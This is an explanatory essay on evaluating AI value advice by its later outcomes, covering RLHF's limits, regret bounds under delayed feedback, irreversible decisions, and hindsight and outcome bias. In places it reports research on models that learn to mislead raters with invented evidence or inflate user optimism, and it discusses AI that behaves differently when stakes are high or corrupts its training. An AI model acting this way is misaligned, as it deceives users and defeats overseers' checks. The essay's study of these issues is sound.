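# Judging an AI's value choices by their later outcomes

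## Background: judging an AI's choices by what follows from them

When an AI system advises people or acts for them, a judge can score its choices immediately, by whether they look good, or later, by what happens afterward. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely heavily on immediate judgments. Judging by outcomes is slower, but it matters most where immediate judgments are least reliable, as with advice on how to live.

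### Training and testing on raters' judgments

A rater is a person, or a model used in place of one, whose judgments of an AI's output developers use to score or train it. The best-known way of training on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect raters' preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores replace raters' judgments in this last step, and they reproduce the raters' mistakes.

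A rater typically sees two answers to the same question and marks on a scale which is better and by how much. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one. Developers also use similar judgments to test finished models. Visitors to Arena, a public website, compare answers from two models and vote, and many chat applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. People usually give these ratings during the conversation or right after it.

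RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For mathematics and code, developers also use automatic checks of whether an answer is right. This is already a simple way of judging by results, but no such check exists for questions like whether a person should leave a job.

### When raters cannot tell which answer is better

RLHF works well when success is immediately apparent. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of following instructions, explaining something clearly and producing code that works. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes two problems that arise when the rater cannot tell whether an answer is good. A rater who does not understand a correct answer may mark it down, and training then discourages answers of that kind. A rater may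 also give high marks to a wrong answer that looks convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the second kind of error. They gave people a long passage, a question about it, a model's answer with a supporting argument, and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They tested a model before and after RLHF with a reward model trained on Arena votes. After training, people approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more correct. When the answer was wrong, the share of people who accepted it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

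The model was small by today's standards, and the raters' time limit also matters. The correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a limit, so the raters lacked time rather than ability. More time would have helped them, but it helps much less on questions that people get wrong even after careful thought.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. A developer can then infer little about correctness from approval. Training for approval makes this worse, because the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but career advice seems to meet the same definition.

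On questions about values, a rater may also have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real view on, or formed a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They do not want to abandon RLHF. They doubt the ratings in value-laden cases, but accept that many ratings reflect stable preferences, particularly where one answer is plainly better.

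Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system that may be better at the task than its supervisor. Some proposals break a hard judgment into easier ones, for instance by having two models debate in front of a human judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

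### Waiting for the result

The other response is to stop asking raters to predict. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for this as a way to build more capable AI. They object to "human prejudgement", where an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that an AI trained on such scores cannot discover a strategy that is better than the rater realises, because the rater will mark it down. They would instead train on "grounded rewards", signals that come from the world after the AI has acted.

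In one of their examples, an expert can read a cake recipe and guess how the cake will turn out, or someone can bake it, eat it and report whether it was tasty. The person eating it doesn't need to know anything about baking, which is most of the appeal of judging by outcomes. Similarly, a patient can report that a headache has gone without being able to assess the prescription, and an exam result can show whether a tutor's method worked even if nobody understands why.

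The history of science gives some support to the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point to the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Most experts were wrong for decades, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887, and later Einstein's special relativity, overturned the theory. Physicists could correct this mistake because their hypotheses were easy to test. When tests are slow, unclear or dangerous, experts may correct their mistakes late or never.

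In the cake example, the baker wants the cake to taste good, so the goal determines which result to check. The same is true for someone who studies Spanish to learn the language, but a request for advice about life may not come with such a clear goal. Silver and Sutton recognise that goals vary and suggest letting the user's stated aims and later feedback determine which signals count. People then still exercise judgment, but in choosing what to measure instead of scoring the action.

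Foresight evaluation means judging an action before its consequences have occurred, as when the expert scores the recipe. Hindsight evaluation means judging it after the consequences, real or simulated, are visible, as when someone scores the recipe after eating the cake. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's foresight value as the benefit that person expects, given what they believe after talking with the AI. Because the AI has helped form those beliefs, it can raise its score by making the user more optimistic. In the paper's experiments with simulated users, RLHF raised satisfaction while real benefit fell.

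Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time, and outcome quality is how good the result was. Someone who drives home drunk has made a bad decision even if they arrive safely. A traveller who allows three hours for a one-hour trip to the airport has made a good decision, even if a bridge closure makes them miss the flight.

A value choice depends on what matters as well as on facts. For example, someone deciding whether to take a job that pays more but leaves less time for their children could know everything about how both jobs would go and still be unsure. Which of two roads is quicker, by contrast, is a question of fact that can be settled by timing the trip on each.

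### The career adviser, an invented example

In this invented example, an AI career adviser tells its users whether to leave their jobs or stay. One user is a 38-year-old accountant with a secure job at an insurance company. A friend has offered her a job at a new firm, at two-thirds of her current salary plus a share in the business. The adviser asks about her savings, her family and how she feels about her present work, and then recommends that she leave, which she does.

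| When she judges the advice | What has happened | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| End of the chat | Nothing yet; she has a plan and feels relieved | Very good |
| After one year | The firm is short of customers and half her savings are gone | Bad |
| After ten years | The firm closed in its third year; a former client hired her, and she likes that work more than any she has had, though she earns less than her old colleagues | Good |

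The advice is the same in every row. An ordinary training set would contain only the verdict given at the end of the chat. There are obvious reasons to prefer a later verdict, but it is hard to obtain and interpret.

The most obvious of them is the delay. A developer who wants to know how advice turned out after ten years has to wait ten years. By then the model that gave it will probably be long out of use, and other people will have asked its successors the same question. Studies of AI advice have covered much shorter periods. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, in which participants talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes about matters such as their health. Of those who had such a discussion, 75% reported following the advice, but it did not improve their well-being. According to Popular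 Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the chat and again two weeks later. That is long enough to show that people may act on advice without gaining from it, but far too short to judge the accountant's move, since she might still be working out her notice.

Because she left, nobody can observe what would have happened if she had stayed. The insurer might have closed her department in the second year, in which case the adviser spared her a redundancy, or it might have promoted her into a job she loved. Her verdict after ten years compares the life she had with a guess about the life she would have had, so a different guess can change the verdict even if every fact in the table stays the same.

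Even if the user could see both lives in full, she would still have to decide which was better. One has more money in it, and the other has more interesting work and some frightening years near the start. A developer who scores the AI adviser on users' incomes has made that decision for her, and would have made it differently by scoring job satisfaction. Waiting can show how things went, but not how much each part of a life should count, which in a value choice is a large part of what she wanted help with.

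Finally, while the rater at the end of the chat had to predict too much, a later reviewer knows how things went, which should not count. Suppose a reviewer reads the transcript at the end of the first year, knowing that the accountant's friend's firm is failing. The accountant's remark that the firm has two customers so far then looks like a warning that no competent adviser could have missed. A reviewer who reads the same line after ten years may admire the adviser's nerve. Neither is judging only what the adviser could have known. People tend to judge a decision partly by results that were down to luck, a habit that psychologists call outcome bias.

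### "Alignment myopia"

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, argue that current alignment methods suffer from "alignment myopia", a "narrow focus on immediate preferences, and insufficient attention to longer-term consequences". They write that RLHF and similar methods assume that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them and society over time. They doubt this because preferences change, conflict with one another and lean towards immediate satisfaction. Their doubt grows as people come to use the same systems every day, since small effects can then add up.

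They collect evidence of such effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. In one year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first and then gradually lost expertise. A satisfaction rating taken in the early months could easily have recorded the gain and missed the loss.

This is a reason for concern more than proof that the training method is at fault. The paper is a review of other people's studies of AI use, and Denton and colleagues say that current alignment methods are not the only cause of the harms they describe. They also concede that long-term effects are hard to trace to a particular model behavior, because so much else happens in a user's life.

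A longer time horizon is also not enough by itself. Their cautionary example is the recommender system, software that picks which videos or posts a person sees. Its designers first optimised for clicks and later for long-term value, which they mostly measured by whether users kept coming back, even though people can keep coming back to something that harms them.

Paternalism remains a danger, since a system trained for people's long-term good may override what they want now, and people disagree about what a good life is. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state openly whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Anderson and colleagues, who make a similar case against training for approval, would leave more of these decisions to the user. They propose that companies offer at least one mode built for long-term well-being. Users would choose this mode themselves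 and could overrule the AI's objections.

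## When outcomes cannot serve as the test: irreversible and one-off decisions

People can learn from a bad result only if they can still repair the harm or choose differently next time. So before setting a date to judge a decision by its outcomes, a developer has to check whether outcomes can test it at all. Waiting can fail in three ways. The harm may be beyond repair by the time anyone sees it. There may be only one case, which leaves no way to tell a bad choice from bad luck. Or the people who would have judged the result may be dead or no longer have the power to act on it.

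These failures often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A surgeon's fatal mistake can't be undone, but a hospital that performs the same operation thousands of times can learn from the deaths. A country can reverse a change to its voting system, but it has only one case from which to judge the effects. A government that abolishes its audit office may do damage that would be easy to undo but that no one is still in a position to find.

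Whether a decision is a one-off also depends on who is asking. For the accountant in the invented example, leaving the insurer is close to a one-off. She could look for another secure job, but she cannot get the ten years back. For the developer of the AI adviser, she is one of many thousands of users, and the next user can benefit from what happened to her.

### Low-stakes decisions and the price of delay

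Outcomes work best as a test when no handful of decisions matters much. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this the "low-stakes" setting, where people care only about an AI system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to choose badly, the developer notices and retrains it before the damage adds up to something serious. The system must also be unable to corrupt its training quickly or seize resources from humans, because either would prevent this correction. Christiano thinks that even in this setting, things could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

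He states the goal in terms of regret, which here means the total value an aligned system would have achieved minus the total value the actual system achieved. The goal is to keep regret to the order of ρk√T, where:

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that a single decision can matter. It is the largest possible gap in expected value between two outputs at one step, assuming that the system is aligned from then on.
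- k is the delay, counted in decisions. The developer can train on everything up to decision t before the system has to make decision t + k.
- "Of the order of" means up to a constant multiple.

Total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks as T grows. If k is 1 and the constant is ignored, the average falls to 1% of ρ after 10,000 decisions. The bound is useful only while ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, and a system could lose all of it and still be within the bound.

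The bound is proportional to k, so it becomes 365 times larger when verdicts arrive after 365 decisions instead of one. Because the average shrinks only with the square root of T, the system would need 365² times as many decisions to bring it back down to 1% of ρ, or about 1.3 billion instead of 10,000.

This is more pessimistic than it needs to be. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, build on an older method in which k copies of a learner take turns making decisions, so that each copy has always seen the outcome of its last decision before it makes the next. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has regret of about √(T/k), so the k copies together have regret of about k√(T/k) = √(kT). A delay of 365 decisions then multiplies regret by √365, or about 19. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*,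 give the same scaling as the best known for general convex losses, the class of problems for which the theory is cleanest.

Even with the better bound, slow verdicts are a serious problem. The bound on average regret is about ρ√(k/T), and for a system that makes decisions at a steady rate, k/T is the delay divided by the time the system has been running. To guarantee an average regret of a tenth of ρ, the system has to run for a hundred times the delay. That means a century if verdicts take one year, and a thousand years if they take ten.

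These are worst-case figures, which hold however the world changes. Joulani and colleagues show that delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it when the world is stable and results vary only by chance. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes a similar difference between the two cases for learners that see only the result of the option they chose. In a stable world, the regret added by delay depends on how many verdicts are outstanding and does not grow with the number of decisions. The career adviser's situation is probably somewhere in between, since some facts about working life last for decades and others change before the verdict comes in.

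Christiano admits two gaps in his argument. The proof of the regret bound covers only convex losses, which neural networks do not have, though he expects something similar to hold for them. The argument also assumes that the developer can work out how good each output was. Christiano notes that this is unrealistic, because the better decision may depend on facts that nobody gets feedback on for years. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people believe at the time. This means the developer has to judge decisions with such delayed feedback by what people could foresee when the decisions were made.

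### Harm that nobody can repair

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies situations where even one mistake can be unacceptable. In the paper, "catastrophe" means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle as well as larger disasters. The AI's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step, given that none has happened yet. An AI that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps.

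An AI that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions has learned well by the usual standard, particularly if its mistakes are becoming rarer. But if each mistake carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 100 is about 0.6% (0.95^100). Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

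Trial and error cannot achieve this. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An AI has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot know beforehand which is which. It cannot ignore an untried action, which may be the good one, but it cannot safely try it either, because the outcome is permanent by the time the AI learns which action it took.

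Both papers therefore give the AI a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. The AI can ask what the mentor would do in the current situation. Regret is now the gap between the mentor's performance and the AI's. The aim is for the AI to become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

Access to a mentor is not enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. The 2024 paper proves that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions, then in the worst case the AI is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. In each region, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one region doesn't help in any other. There are far more regions than questions, so the AI has to guess in most of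 them, and it is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough decisions these risks add up to make catastrophe almost certain.

The result becomes positive if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. "Simple enough" means that the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how flexibly a family of policies can fit arbitrary patterns of answers. The AI gives every candidate policy a weight. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of each policy that gives a different answer. Otherwise it draws a policy according to these weights, but before taking the action that policy selects, it looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it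 finds none, it asks for help. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. As the number of decisions grows, total regret and the share of decisions that need a question both go to zero.

This guarantee depends on several other assumptions:

- The mentor must be almost always safe, since the AI is only promised to do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.
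- Advice must carry over between similar situations. Using the mentor's answer from a nearby situation may cost at most a constant times the distance between the two. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot, for example, should usually call for the same decision.
- The AI must be able to measure that similarity without error. The follow-up compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

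The follow-up extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, in worlds where some states are irreversible and nobody resets the AI. Its algorithm needs on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions, where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million decisions require about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Describing the situation of someone thinking of leaving a job would surely take more than ten numbers.

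The AI does not learn from outcomes in either paper. It never sees its own payoffs, because a payoff in this model is a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and people can observe only whether a catastrophe happened. The AI relies on the mentor's judgment instead, so this is foresight evaluation again, with the weakness that Wen and colleagues found in raters who approved convincing wrong answers. A surgeon makes a good mentor because other surgeons have already operated on thousands of patients and seen the results. It is hard to see where a reliable mentor would come from for a decision that nobody has made before.

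### What one safe result is worth

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to take an action that carries either a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster, but nobody knows which. The system takes the action and nothing goes wrong. A safe result had a 99% chance if the risk was 1% and a 90% chance if it was 10%, so it favours the lower risk by a factor of 1.1 (0.99/0.90). Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now put the chance that the risk was 1% at 52%.

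A disaster would have been much more informative. It is ten times as likely under the high risk as under the low one, so it would have raised the same person's confidence that the risk was high from 50% to 91%. When a decision is irreversible, the most informative result is therefore one that people cannot recover from.

Evidence from safe results accumulates slowly. It takes about 24 in a row to shift the odds between a 1% risk and a 10% risk by a factor of ten in favor of the lower risk. After about 300 safe trials in a row (strictly, 299), a developer can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, because if it were 1% per trial, the chance of 300 safe trials in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Decisions whose failures are common and bearable need a different calculation, because the developer can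 count failures as well as successes.

The 300 trials also have to be independent and carry the same risk. If 300 users take similar advice in the same month and the economy then does well, the developer learns only how the advice works out in a good economy, so the 300 outcomes are closer to one trial than to 300. If the developer retrains the model halfway through, the first 150 trials tested a different system from the last 150.

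A decision that really is unique cannot be repeated, but people can group it with similar ones. The accountant's friend has founded only one firm, but the share of other people's small firms that survived is a reasonable place to start. However, a unique case belongs to many groups at once. New firms in general, new firms with two customers, and new firms run by people whose friends would trust them with their savings may all have different survival rates, and the outcome of her one case cannot show which group was the right one to use.

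### Records that only survivors can read

A disaster that kills everyone who might have studied it will not appear in any records that people are alive to read. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate natural risks from Earth's history will underestimate them for this reason. They call this effect the "anthropic shadow", meaning the part of possible history that nobody could observe because it would have left no observers.

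The simplest model from Ćirković and colleagues has two numbers. P is the chance that a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also remain on the 500 planets without an eruption. That leaves 550 planets with people, and only 50 of these, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events that would certainly kill everyone, people should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

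Ćirković and colleagues apply this reasoning to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions, extreme solar flares and particle colliders. Physicists had argued that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to notice if they had. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raise the same objection to the argument that such events must be rare because life has lasted nearly four billion years. They instead use Earth's formation date, which the selection effect does not bias. If events that sterilise whole regions of space were frequent, observers should expect to find themselves on a planet that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this puts the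 rate of the worst kind of physics disaster below one in a billion per year.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the correction is a mistake, because survival is itself evidence. If eruptions were frequent and usually fatal, life would probably not have lasted this long, so its survival counts in favour of a low rate. Survivors should also expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest, but the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate.

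The chance of a history with k eruptions in n periods, all of which people survived, is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k. A historian can estimate P by finding the value that makes the actual history most likely. The factor Q^k does not depend on P, so it does not affect the estimate, which is k/n, just as in estimating the bias of a coin. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters has the same structure, so it also gives the observed frequency as the estimate.

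The figure of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors will find if P is known to be 0.5, but the historian knows what survivors have found and wants to know P. Suppose that survivors look back over 20 periods and find eruptions in about one in eleven. Life would have had about a six in a million chance of lasting 20 periods if P were 0.5, and about an 18% chance if P were one in eleven.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and was never in danger herself. If an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, she could have discovered it, so no part of that history is in shadow for her, and she would estimate P from the observed frequency. A person on Earth can have all the same facts except about which of the two they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change the estimate.

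The main question is whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas says they may, because what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had. He concedes that one step in his argument, about how the number of observers should affect ordinary reasoning about chances, is bound to be controversial. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, independently defends the simple estimate, though its author worries about disagreeing with so many clever people. Thomas seems to have the stronger argument when the risk is constant and the record is long.

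Settling the dispute would not help much with new technology, which has no long record for either side to interpret. Ordinary survivorship bias would also remain. Thomas gives the example of someone who finds ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because choosing living people guaranteed the result. A developer who asks the career adviser's long-standing users how its advice turned out is doing much the same, since the people it ruined have probably stopped using it.

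The people judging an outcome may also survive it and see exactly what went wrong, but have no means of changing it. Christiano's condition that an AI system must not be able to seize resources or corrupt its training addresses this case. Better statistics would not help, and the protection has to be in place before the decision.

### When near misses and small trials can stand in

An obvious reply is that people rarely face a disaster without warning, because they see near misses and can try things on a small scale first. Whether this applies to advanced AI is a long-running disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks such AI will probably be disastrous, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people will reach the "first critical try" without the simple, robust methods that fields normally find only after decades of work. Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*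 that this conflates two claims. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thinks people can still learn from experiments and failures before it.

How much small cases can reveal about a large one depends on how they are related. Suppose one dangerous incident in ten ends in catastrophe and the other nine are near misses. A 1% risk of catastrophe per trial then means a 10% risk of an incident, and 29 trials without an incident are enough to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. That is a tenth of the number needed when only catastrophes count, but it depends on the one-in-ten ratio being right. If half of all incidents end in catastrophe, the same 29 trials only rule out a catastrophe risk above 5%.

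People cannot estimate that fraction from the absence of catastrophes, but they sometimes understand the mechanism well enough to calculate it. When two aircraft pass too close together, engineers can calculate from their speeds and positions how often such an encounter would end in a collision. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by looking for the asteroids themselves, so they no longer depend mainly on counting craters.

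Surviving several disasters is also evidence that they are not usually fatal. The chance of surviving two is 1% if each has a 90% chance of killing everybody, and 81% if each has a 10% chance. Someone who has seen no disasters has learned nothing about how deadly they are. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago may have been a near miss for humanity. Ćirković and colleagues note that it may have cut the human population to around a thousand.

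The formal work on asking for help does not yet cover learning from bad but survivable experiences. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning, but they leave this kind of learning to future work. They accept that people sometimes notice close calls, but doubt that anyone could observe the exact probability of catastrophe.

Small trials are a poor guide when the harm appears only at scale. If the AI adviser tells 300 people to retrain for a profession that is short of staff, most of them may do well. If it tells a million people, the shortage ends and many find no work. No trial with 300 users would reveal this. Trials may also mislead if an AI system can tell that the stakes are low and behaves differently when they are high. That possibility is one reason the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is hard to settle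 by experiment.

A small trial is most useful when it is reversible and tests the thing that could go wrong. The accountant might keep her job at the insurer and do her friend's books on Saturdays for three months. She would find out whether she likes the work and whether her friend pays on time, and she could stop whenever she wanted. But she would learn much less about whether the firm will still have customers in its third year.

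## Telling a good decision from a lucky one, and keeping hindsight out

Even where people can learn from outcomes, a single outcome is weak evidence about the decision behind it, because luck affects the result too.

Suppose that good career advice turns out well 70% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time, and that an adviser gives 100 pieces of each. Then 30 of the good pieces turn out badly and 50 of the bad ones turn out well. A developer who judges each piece by how it turned out will be wrong about 80 of the 200, or 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

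Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, regard the difference between a good decision and a lucky one as elementary. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes one analyst who called every decision a bet, to be judged by the stakes and the odds. People outside the profession agree less about whether the result should count.

### Whether the result should count at all

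Philosophers distinguish what someone ought to do given the facts from what they ought to do given their evidence. In an example Frank Jackson published in 1991, a doctor can prescribe drug A, which will relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. One of two other drugs, B and C, would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If B is the cure, she ought to prescribe B given the facts, but she ought to prescribe A given her evidence, even though she knows A is not the best of the three.

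Some philosophers hold that what people ought to do depends on the facts, even facts they do not know. They argue that people who ask for advice want to know which option is best, and that a pharmacist who knew B was the cure would be right to tell the doctor to prescribe it. Critics usually reply that the doctor cannot act on facts she does not have, and that prescribing B on a guess would be reckless even if it worked. Both sides can accept that "ought" has two useful senses, one based on the facts and the other on the available evidence. Decision quality, as defined earlier, uses the second sense.

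The choice between them affects how a developer should score an AI doctor. Say a cure is worth 100 points, relief 90 and death 0. If the developer scores each patient's result, drug A earns 90 every time and a guess between B and C averages 50, so the AI learns to prescribe A. If the developer instead scores whether the AI picked the drug that turned out to be best, drug A fails every time and a guess passes half the time, so the AI learns to guess, even though half of its guesses kill the patient.

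A related dispute is whether luck should affect blame. In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published a pair of papers on "moral luck", in which a person's moral standing seems to depend on something outside their control. Nagel's best-known example is a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. People blame him far more if he kills someone than if nobody is there, though his driving is the same. Nagel saw no easy solution. The principle that people answer only for what they control seems right, but luck also shapes their characters and the situations they face, so applying the principle consistently would leave very little to blame anyone for.

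Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. On Williams's account, only success can justify the choice to the painter himself, and he cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Even success may not justify it to his family. Williams added that failure would show the project was a mistake if the painter turned out to have no gift for painting, but not if an injury on the journey stopped him.

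This distinction is useful for value choices. The accountant learns a lot about whether she was right to want her own firm if she finds that she hates chasing clients, but little if a burst pipe ruins the office. In either case, the adviser may have given good advice based on what it could find out. Its developer might still owe her compensation even if the advice was good when she received it, because who should bear a loss is a separate question from how good the decision was.

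### What knowing the result does to a reviewer

Even reviewers who want to judge only the decision find it hard to ignore the outcome. In the best-known demonstration, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing more. The other four groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

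Students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who had read no ending gave a Gurkha victory a 21% chance, compared with 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Hindsight bias appeared in all 24 comparisons across the events, with reading that an outcome had occurred raising its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average.

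The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Students rated its relevance at 4.3 out of 7 if they were given no ending and at 5.8 if they had read that the British won.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked another class to guess how uninformed students had answered. People seemed either not to notice how much the ending had changed their view or to be unable to undo the change.

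Attempts to repeat this study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication catalogue, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, with 890 participants, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main analysis, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed replication is described in almost the same words, so the two may share data. Many other kinds of study have found hindsight bias, including some with surgeons and voters, but a developer should not assume that it will always be as large as in the 1975 study.

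Hindsight bias distorts a reviewer's estimate of the odds, but outcome bias can appear even when nobody disputes the odds. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a list of medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

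In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each saw only one ending, as a real reviewer would. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a larger gap than in the original. This is much stronger evidence than Fischhoff's design provides, although it comes from a single scenario.

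The participants might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Telling reviewers how the rejected option would have turned out can therefore bias them too.

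Outcome bias also affects whom people trust. In another of the experiments, 111 students imagined a classmate drawing a card from one of two decks. A red card would win $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was less than half red, but it was a mistake after a red card. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less, even though switching had been the better decision in that case.

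Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect in a setting closer to the review of a real decision. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. One group heard a planning hearing on whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter in case of a flood. The others heard a trial with matching witnesses, in which the city had not hired anyone and debris stuck under the bridge had caused a flood that damaged a bakery. The instructions led both groups to favour hiring an operator only if the chance of a flood had been above 10%.

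According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of those at the hearing wanted the city to hire an operator, but 56.9% of those at the trial said it should have. The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, describes a similar study of a railway that kept running despite an order to stop. Before any accident, 33% of participants thought it should not operate. After a crash and a toxic spill, 67% called the decision to operate negligent.

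### When a result is fair evidence about the adviser

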